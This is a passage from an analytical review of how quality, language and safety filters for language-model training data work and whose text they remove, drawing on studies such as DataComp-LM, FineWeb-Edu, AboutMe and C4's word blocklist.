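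It also depends on the reference set. These results come from models trained at the lower learning rate, with each classifier keeping the 10% of data it scored highest. The result without a classifier comes from a separate comparison that used the same training settings.

| Reference set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No quality classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
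| Approximation of GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

On CORE, only one of the four classifiers did better than no classifier. Li and colleagues couldn't measure much of the variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but Wikipedia's 2.6-point deficit is hard to reconcile with the idea that Wikipedia is simply better text. The winning reference set consists of questions and answers, as do many of the benchmarks, and this similarity of format may explain some of its advantage. The advantage probably doesn't come from leaked test questions, since removing text that overlapped with MMLU didn't lower the score.

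FineWeb-Edu's gains were largest on tests of school knowledge. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Compared with unfiltered FineWeb, the educational subset raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion, roughly eight times as many. The FineWeb-Edu model was also better than the unfiltered FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but it was worse at predicting broad web text and Reddit posts.

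Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and compared it with one trained on their own data. After 280 billion tokens each, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3% on MMLU and theirs scored 50.8%. The datasets differ in text extraction and deduplication as well as in their classifiers. The gap nearly vanished when Li and colleagues scored answers by the probability of their full text instead of a single answer letter. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how well each model handled lettered options rather than how much it knew.

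Open training pipelines still use these designs. *EngGPT2* (2026) trains a language model partly on FineWeb-Edu, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu prompt, adding only the page's language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses a large model to grade 500,000 German pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trains one small model for each criterion.

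Other developers combine the designs. *MiniCPM4* (2025) uses a fastText classifier whose reference set includes instruction data, synthetic textbooks and pages that a large model graded above 4. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, also trains fastText on a large model's grades. Its grading scheme fixes gambling and adult content at 0 and keeps advertising and property listings below 3. Such rules show what the developers meant by quality more clearly than a list of reference documents does.

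### Filtered text compared with its reference set

The usual rationale for a quality classifier is that developers would train on the reference set if it were big enough, and the classifier finds more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. For each of several reference sets, they trained a logistic regression on page embeddings and kept the highest-scoring fraction of the web data. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on that fraction, without repeating any text.

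Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier half of ARC. But when the reference set was mathematical pages, very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining text was too specialised. For most reference sets, mild filtering made models better at predicting the reference text itself, but further filtering made them worse. With the strictest filtering for OpenOrca (synthetic instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text), models predicted the reference text less well than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

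This can happen because the ratio formula gives low scores to documents in the reference set that look like ordinary web text, so the classifier also rejects similar pages in the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score and measured each model's performance on every tenth. As the cut became stricter, the models kept improving on the top tenth and got sharply worse on the bottom tenth. Separately, fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth improved its ARC accuracy, while fine-tuning it on the same amount of text from all of KnowledgePile did not.

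Filtered data can beat the reference set used to filter it. A model trained on the reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on web text filtered with that set reached 53.8%. The reference set was the top 20% of the crawl according to an earlier classifier trained on OpenOrca, rather than a curated collection, because OpenOrca was too small to train the model on. A second classifier, trained on that top 20%, then selected the best 1%. Since stricter cuts usually raised accuracy, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the second classifier from that of keeping 1% instead of 20%.

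The paper attributes the gains mainly to removing bad text, as its title suggests. Some evidence supports this. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, perhaps because the middling pages were more diverse. But removing the worst text can't be the whole explanation for better benchmark scores. In DataComp-LM, tightening the cut from the top 20% to the top 10% raised CORE from 38.7 to 41.0, even though the pages removed had all scored higher than 80% of the pool. At that level, filtering seems to work more by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks than by removing bad text.

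Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. If dataset A is cleaner than dataset B, a model trained on A should do at least as well on B as a model trained on B itself. This is possible because training is imperfect and models may learn more efficiently from clean text. The researchers first tried the test on data they had degraded by shuffling the words in some documents. As expected, models trained on data with fewer shuffled documents usually did better, even on the more heavily shuffled data. Datasets ranked by a quality classifier showed no such pattern, so a higher score didn't mean cleaner text in this sense.

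It is less clear how strict the cut should be. According to a heading in an appendix to the paper, the best threshold varies with compute, but the text below it reports no clear trend once noise is taken into account. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) provides better evidence that compute matters. It compares unfiltered web text with datasets that had passed different filters, including the DataComp-LM one. The unfiltered text gave the lowest prediction loss, but only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Prediction loss can worsen while benchmark accuracy improves, as it did with OpenOrca, so this result doesn't show that a large model trained on unfiltered text would score higher on MMLU.

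### Length, format and style

A classifier can separate a reference set from the crawl by any difference between them, including differences unrelated to quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier favoured short pages because OpenOrca's texts were shorter than those in the crawl. Changing the mix of lengths in the reference set didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when they also selected shorter texts for the negative set. Their KnowledgePile classifier didn't favour short pages, so developers have to check each combination of reference and negative set.

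Format can have the same effect. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines extreme cases from a classifier built like the DataComp-LM one. The top-ranked page, with a quality probability of 100%, contained an item about a fashion label raising supplies for medical workers. The paper suggests that the classifier may also have learned to treat news articles as low quality, because they are common in the negative set and rare among questions and answers. A few odd cases can't establish this, but it would follow from the ratio formula.

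The FineWeb-Edu design doesn't use random web pages as a contrast, but its scores still depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) sampled 100,000 FineWeb pages and told a large model to rewrite them in Wikipedia's style without adding or dropping facts or changing the length by more than 10%. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

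FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by more. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. According to the paper's abstract, the rewriting moved about 7% of documents from failing FineWeb-Edu's filter to passing it. The body of the paper gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of its input.

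One rewritten page was a review of a cup of chocolate tea. The first-person original scored 0.52. The new version, which had a heading and said "the user" had prepared a notable cup of tea, scored 2.76. If the developers round scores, as they did for FineWeb-Edu, 2.76 becomes 3, and the review enters a dataset of educational text. The score for a lesson plan on binary code barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15, perhaps because the original was already plainly educational.

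The developers intended style to have some effect on scores. The FineWeb-Edu prompt mentions disorganised presentation and rewards clear, consistent writing, so a tidier version of a useful page should score higher, but that can't justify the tea review's score.

The large model's grades may be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 pages with the same prompt, and the human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. But the researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary web pages.

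### What "quality" can mean

Human judgements of quality predicted training results poorly. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI researchers and students to judge 499 web pages as good or bad for training, and gave them a list of the benchmarks for evaluating the model. Three annotators judged each page, and any two agreed 71% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues then compared several filters with these judgements. A filter that used a language model to judge whether each page was suitable for training matched people best. Given a page people approved of and one they rejected, it ranked the approved page higher about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for fastText classifiers. Yet a model trained on the pages it selected scored about 28.5 on CORE, while models trained on several of the fastText selections scored above 31. People may favour a narrower range of text than a model needs,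 though Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

In practice, developers choose the reference set or prompt that gives the best benchmark scores, so the benchmarks end up defining quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) explicitly defines quality as predicted usefulness for training, which is only a proxy for benchmark performance. Some developers skip the reference set and rank pages by their similarity to the benchmarks. In a comparison in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, one such filter, BETR, led to an average benchmark score of 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for a DataComp-LM classifier and 51.3% for a classifier trained on a large model's grades. Ranking pages by similarity to the benchmarks therefore appears to work best when the aim is a higher score on known benchmarks.

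A "quality" score can therefore be a legitimate measure, but of something narrower than the word suggests. A developer can test whether filtering with a classifier improves a model's performance on a given set of tasks at a given training budget, and the gains can be large. But a gain on school science questions doesn't show that the rejected pages were bad, or useless for repairing an accordion or understanding a Reddit argument. Even large models need a more specific instruction than "quality" when they grade text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that asking for overall text quality could produce inconsistent grades in preliminary tests, so the project graded educational value, scientific content and toxicity separately.

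A page can score highly and still be false. The reference-set classifiers learn which words distinguish one collection from another, and none of the five points in FineWeb-Edu's prompt depends on whether the information is correct. A fluent, well-organised page recommending the wrong cure for a disease could score as highly as one recommending the right cure.

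## Whose text quality and language filters remove

Web pages rarely carry reliable information about who wrote them, so researchers can't directly count whose writing a filter removes. They infer this from proxies such as a school's ZIP code, a website's "about" page, the dialect of a text or the faces in a photograph. Each proxy has its own errors, and in one case they are large enough to put a main result in doubt.

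For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They scored the articles with their reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter, which gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit. They then matched 968 of the schools to education records and to census data for their ZIP codes, and used regression to estimate how the average score changed with each characteristic when the others were held constant.

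Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in areas that were more urban, better educated or wealthier. Each effect was small. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was about 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high, where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where the county's rural share was 14 percentage points lower.

The effects add up. By these estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 10 points higher than one in a 60% rural county where 15% do, if it also had four times as many students and local homes cost four times as much. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, a page scoring 0.3 had a 0.8% chance of being kept and one scoring 0.4 had a 1.5% chance, so a 10-point gap can nearly double a page's chance of being kept.

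However, all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. When the researchers added the local Republican vote share, which is closely correlated with rural population, the effects of rural population and home values were no longer statistically significant. The schools weren't a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The ZIP code data also describe students' neighbours more accurately than the students themselves.

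### Subject matter

Some of the gap between schools may come from what their students write about. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport 25 points higher. An interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while an article about the Nike advertisement featuring the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

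The same researchers used the filter to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam for learners of English. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04. The examiners' grades mattered far less than the topic, with a correlation of only 0.12 between grade and filter score. The filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets did not differ significantly, and an article spreading disinformation about Covid scored 0.98.

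In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) linked these topic preferences to website owners' occupations. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract what the owners wrote about their work and location. They then ran ten filters on another randomly chosen page from each site. To compare the classifiers, they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages in one test and kept only the highest-scoring 10% in another. If a classifier ignored occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would be removed in the first test and kept in the second.

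| Reference set | Among the most removed | Removed in the bottom 10% | Among the most retained | Kept in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books, Reddit links (GPT-3 design) | Home inspectors | 33% | Correspondents | 38% |
| Reddit links | Home inspectors | 31% | Game developers | 43% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters | 25% | Correspondents | 32% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners | 21% | Sopranos | 33% |

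The pages that scored well resemble the reference sets, since Reddit users link to a lot of technology news and Wikipedia has a great deal about classical musicians. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower under all four classifiers, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23), and no classifier's scores correlated significantly with salary. Lucy and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the pages, so some of the home inspectors' pages that were removed may have been repetitive advertising that a developer would want to remove.

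These preferences are specific to one classifier and don't necessarily carry over to another language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared the topics in Romanian and English web text before and after educational filtering. Food and dining made up a similar share of the text in both languages before filtering, but the Romanian classifier increased that share and the English one reduced it.

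### Length and layout

A filter can also favour some occupations even if it ignores what a page is about. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher language model remove pages with fewer than 50 words, too much repetition, or fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". In *AboutMe*, the length rule affected 20% of pages and the repetition rules affected 13%.

Together the Gopher rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors' pages. A jeweller's page may consist of photographs with a few words under each, while a counsellor has to explain the service in prose. Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from heavily filtered topics and found many that listed products or had probably relied on images. Such pages may be useful to customers but contain little for a language model to learn from.

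The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, and most of the classifiers also gave individuals higher scores on average. This surprised the researchers, who had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. Length and layout also help explain the result, since organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, even within the same topic.

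The GPT-3 filter also gives longer texts higher scores. In the school newspapers, an opinion piece twice as long scored 9 points higher, other things being equal, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A short personal account therefore tends to score lower whoever writes it, and if people in some communities write more of them, those communities are at a greater disadvantage.

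### English pages that fail the English test

Language identification classifiers are meant to separate English pages from the rest, but they usually score a whole page at once. Suppose an accordion repairer in Osaka writes a guide in English and adds a Japanese translation under each paragraph. The Japanese may pull the page's English score below the threshold, and the filter then removes both versions.

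Lucy and colleagues tested four language classifiers on whole pages and on individual paragraphs. Regions whose pages scored lower had more paragraphs that the classifiers labelled as non-English, with an average correlation of −0.79. Many of these paragraphs really were in another language, such as Chinese on East Asian sites and Polish on Eastern European ones. Others were in English but misclassified, for instance because they contained names of products, people or places outside the main English-speaking countries. Scoring paragraphs separately would help with pages that mix languages, but not with misclassified English.

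One of the four classifiers, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, but it removed only about 5% of pages overall. If it had removed 4% of the European pages and 9.6% of the Asian ones, for example, it would still have kept Asian pages at 0.94 times the rate of European ones. The test also removed every page that scored below 0.99, while the Pile, a dataset filtered with CLD2, used a threshold of 0.5. The test of fastText, the classifier in Olmo's pipeline, was closer to real use. The lowest-scoring tenth of pages in that test scored below 0.68, and Olmo removes pages that score below 0.65.

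Part of the regional gap comes from subject matter, because 29% of the East Asian sites fell into one low-scoring topic, industrial equipment. But a gap remained when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, length and whether the owner was an individual. Their regressions imply that a North American page scores 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations higher than a comparable Asian page, depending on the language classifier.

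With the GPT-3 design, the North American page would score slightly lower, by 0.06 standard deviations. Pages about news and cleaning services differed far more, by about 1 standard deviation. So a page's topic matters much more to this quality classifier than where the page comes from, and the disadvantage for Asian pages arises mainly in language identification. National wealth doesn't seem to explain it, since Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its scores once they left out China.

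These figures probably understate the effect of language filters. Lucy and colleagues built the dataset only from pages that fastText had scored above 0.5, so the Osaka guide might never have entered the study. They also tested each filter alone, whereas a real pipeline runs several, and small disadvantages multiply. Their location labels were right for about 91% of websites, and the errors would tend to blur regional differences.

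### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, spoken by many, but not all, African Americans. A speaker might say "he at home" without "is", or "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training corpora for AAL. They used a classifier trained on tweets and counted a document as AAL if the classifier gave AAL the highest probability of any label.

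| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, at the top, had relatively little filtering, and FineWeb-Edu, at the bottom, had some of the strictest filtering. The RedPajama-v2 figure is uncertain. Its margin of error is ±0.09 percentage points, and the paper's raw counts give a different figure, 0.39%, perhaps because the researchers averaged over files of different sizes.

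The most informative comparison is between FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, where the share of documents labelled AAL is about thirty times lower. By the selection formula, the filter kept these documents at roughly one-thirtieth of the average rate.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly. They used equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in AAL and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans, as labelled by their classifier with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Four of the 16 appear to be separate criteria from a single system, QuRating, so their results are probably not independent.

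A bigger problem is that many of those documents may not have been in AAL. Three native speakers with experience in linguistics or language technology checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it gave 0.9 or more. The classifier was less reliable when it was more confident. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

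The filter test used only documents from the high-confidence range, where the speakers had found AAL in 23% to 31% of texts. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, at least two-thirds of the supposed AAL documents contained none, and a filter that scores a list of search terms below ordinary prose is working correctly. The AAL documents were also shorter, averaging 510 in length against 785, and many filters score longer texts higher. The thirteen results are therefore weak evidence that filters score the dialect itself lower, and the same doubt applies to the thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu.

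Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference text, which is odd if the filters respond mainly to grammar, since Wikipedia is written in formal mainstream English. Subject matter may explain it. In *AboutMe*, a Wikipedia-trained classifier put 21% of pages about music in its top tenth, and a lot of the text labelled AAL is about hip hop. But five of the 16 filters used Wikipedia, and at least two of those still scored the AAL documents lower, so including it clearly isn't enough on its own.

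A second experiment used text that was more likely to be in AAL: transcripts of interviews and conversations, hip hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts the highest scores. But the experiment had no matching transcripts in mainstream English, so it can't isolate the effect of dialect either. A cleaner test would score the same passages in both varieties, much as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did when they rewrote pages in Wikipedia's style.

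There is some evidence that filtering changes which features of the dialect remain. Leaving out "is" was the feature software detected most often in a version of C4 made without a word blocklist, but it was much less common in the standard version.

### The source of the text

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. Transcripts of natural speech scored relatively well, but few of them are online. The AAL that web crawls do collect is often a poor record of how people talk. Among the C4 texts with features of AAL, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

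The selection formula implies that the source and the filter both matter. If AAL makes up 0.18% of a pool, a neutral filter would leave it at 0.18%, much of it lyrics and keyword lists. A developer who wants natural conversation in the training data would therefore gain more from new sources than from a fairer filter. But FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu share a source, so the thirtyfold difference between them must come from filtering, whatever the labelled documents contain. A developer who added transcripts and then ran the same educational filter on them could lose much of the gain.

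Including more AAL in training data doesn't necessarily help its speakers. The annotators considered 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, although they agreed only slightly on this. Deas and colleagues also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model may need enough examples to understand a dialect but have no reason to imitate it.

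### Captioned images

Developers of image-text datasets often filter with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers. The filter measures how similar the two lists are and removes pairs that match poorly. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a testbed for image-text data, and kept the best-matching 30%, as DataComp's developers had.

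Filtering image-caption pairs by CLIP score is meant to check whether a caption describes its image, but it also filters by language, because CLIP was trained on English captions and its scores are less meaningful for other languages. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 48% of those with English captions passed. Filtering would raise the English share of the sample from 35.5% to about 57%. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. That gap was smaller among English captions, but it didn't always disappear.

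Hong and colleagues ran face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept about 11,000 that showed a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after. With a second labelling method, the gap grew less, from about 26% to 39%. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities also passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms.

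Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which groups that start with little data lose a larger share of it. The pattern also holds within age groups. Among people the software judged to be under 20, images labelled female were more common than those labelled male and passed more often, while above that age the trend reversed. Race is an exception, because by the second method images labelled Black had the highest pass rate, ahead of Latino, White and Asian, even though White faces made up two-thirds of the sample.

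All of these labels are guesses by software whose error rates differ between groups. Captions are also better on some websites than others, so a group could have a low pass rate because of where its pictures appear. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't claim that a person's identity caused the filter to reject an image. They didn't train any models on the filtered data.

### Effects on trained models

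Researchers have barely tested how removing text affects a model's behaviour. They would have to train similar models with and without a given filter, then measure how well each handles a dialect or region. Few experiments come close, and the clearest concerns images. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained only on images with English captions to one trained on a global dataset. In one version, both models trained on 1 billion image-caption pairs that had already passed a quality filter, which separates the effect of the English-only rule from that of quality filtering.

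| Test | English only | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects from homes around the world) | 46.05% | 48.28% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 28.21% | 30.67% |
| GeoDE (objects photographed in different regions) | 90.53% | 90.57% |
| ImageNet (general image recognition) | 66.96% | 66.32% |
| COCO (finding the caption for an image) | 56.72% | 52.80% |

The global model did better on two of the three culturally diverse tests and about the same on the third, but worse on the standard benchmarks. *FineVision* (2025), summarizing this work, adds that the English-only filter hurt performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

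Several recent studies trained models on filtered and unfiltered text, and filtering usually helped on the tests they chose. The Romanian study continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and got better results with filtered text on every benchmark. *Repetition over Diversity* found that repeating a small, strictly filtered set of German pages worked better than one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered set. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens each and reported a significant improvement on eight common tasks. These results are good evidence that filtering improves general performance, but they don't measure whether it makes a model worse at understanding regional dialects.

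*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that the answer could depend on scale, because the unfiltered pool overtook the filtered versions earlier in training for larger models. But the comparison used prediction loss, from which we can learn little about any particular group's writing.

A model's poor knowledge of a region doesn't show that a filter caused the gap. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that every model it tested answered questions about US culture better than questions about Indian culture, including models adapted for India. Filters may have removed some Indian material, but the web may also contain less of it than US material, and the study didn't compare models trained with different filters.

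## What safety filters remove from training data

Safety filters remove text that developers have defined as unwanted and keep everything else, whereas developers build most quality classifiers from examples of text they want. The simplest safety filter is a word blocklist, which drops any page containing a listed term. Toxicity classifiers score a passage for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people. Newer classifiers detect dangerous knowledge, such as the science behind biological weapons, which can appear in polite text.

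### Word blocklists

The best-studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4, an English dataset made from an April 2019 web crawl. C4's developers dropped every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the blocklist to see what it had removed.

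The version without the blocklist has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while the standard version has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A single blocklisted word removes a whole page, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

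Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations predicted removal more strongly than words for racial or ethnic identities. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. These included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

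The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned. Documents labelled African American English were therefore kept at about 0.62 times the rate of White-aligned ones. The exact ratio is doubtful because the dialect model was trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues found that such labels are often wrong on web text. A gap is still plausible, because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists to filter web data.

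Some developers apply the same idea to web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address.

### Seven filters on the same pages

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters by counting the named people each removed. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages from Common Crawl. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of named people. Software found the names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The study's "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

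Two of the filters were word lists, the one from C4 and another drawn from HateBase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three were toxicity classifiers. The other two were quality classifiers built much like GPT-3's, with Wikipedia or an open copy of WebText as the reference set. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
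|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier, WebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

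Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that "women are the most impacted by filtering strategies". This is roughly right for the five filters aimed at harm. The C4 list, for example, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But the HateBase list removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women, and Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women at the same rate as mentions of men.

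The gap is reversed and much larger for the quality classifiers. The WebText version removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the C4 list would lower that share to 21.2%, while the WebText classifier would raise it to 24.7%. Running both would give about 24.4% if the filters acted independently.

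The paper excludes quality classifiers because they are poor at finding toxic text, so their removal of text about men can't be a side effect of harm reduction. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a study of harm filters. But a model trains on the text left after every filter has run, so the claim that filtering removes text about women is wrong as a general statement about training data.

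Some of the gap under the harm filters also comes from removals that most developers would want. The most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women before filtering. The removed men had much the same occupations as men in general. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. It also applied the word lists to single sentences, while C4's rule drops the whole page, so C4's real removal rates would be higher.

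The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The HateBase list was even cruder, and its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to".

The WebText quality classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that at least one harm filter had flagged, so flagged text made up a larger share of the data after filtering.

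### Losing the ability to recognise toxicity

Removing toxic text makes a model less likely to produce it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured other effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 made without the word blocklist, after removing documents that scored above various toxicity thresholds on Perspective. This classifier was trained on human ratings of online comments and scores each text from 0 to 1. For one version, they removed the least toxic documents instead.

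| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Models pretrained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic text. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of hate speech and other offensive text before testing it, but this didn't make up for what was missing from pretraining. On every identification test, the best model was the one pretrained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. Heavily filtered data is therefore a poor starting point for a content moderation model.

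The losses in question answering are harder to interpret because the stricter filters also left less text to train on. But having less text can't fully explain the losses, since a quality filter in the same study kept only 46% of the data and still improved average question answering by 0.7.

That quality filter also made models generate more toxic text, which is less surprising given what the WebText classifier kept. This is partly because books in the Pile scored high for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Leaving books out of training made models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it.

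### Adding toxic text on purpose

Few people use a language model straight after pretraining, so its toxicity matters more after developers have finished adjusting it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some toxic training data makes that adjustment easier. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, varying their share of the data from 0% to 25%.

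The main adjustment method was activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic text from harmless text, then pushes the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

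| Training data and adjustment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |

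Before steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model under either weak or medium steering. But steering did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability, so its advantage is smaller than it appears when both models are steered with equal strength. At similar loss (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model was far less toxic on the first set of prompts but slightly more toxic on the second.

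Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also benefited. It left the C4 model at 38.9 on the ToxiGen prompts and the 4chan model at 27.5. The difference was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning, 39.3 against 37.6.

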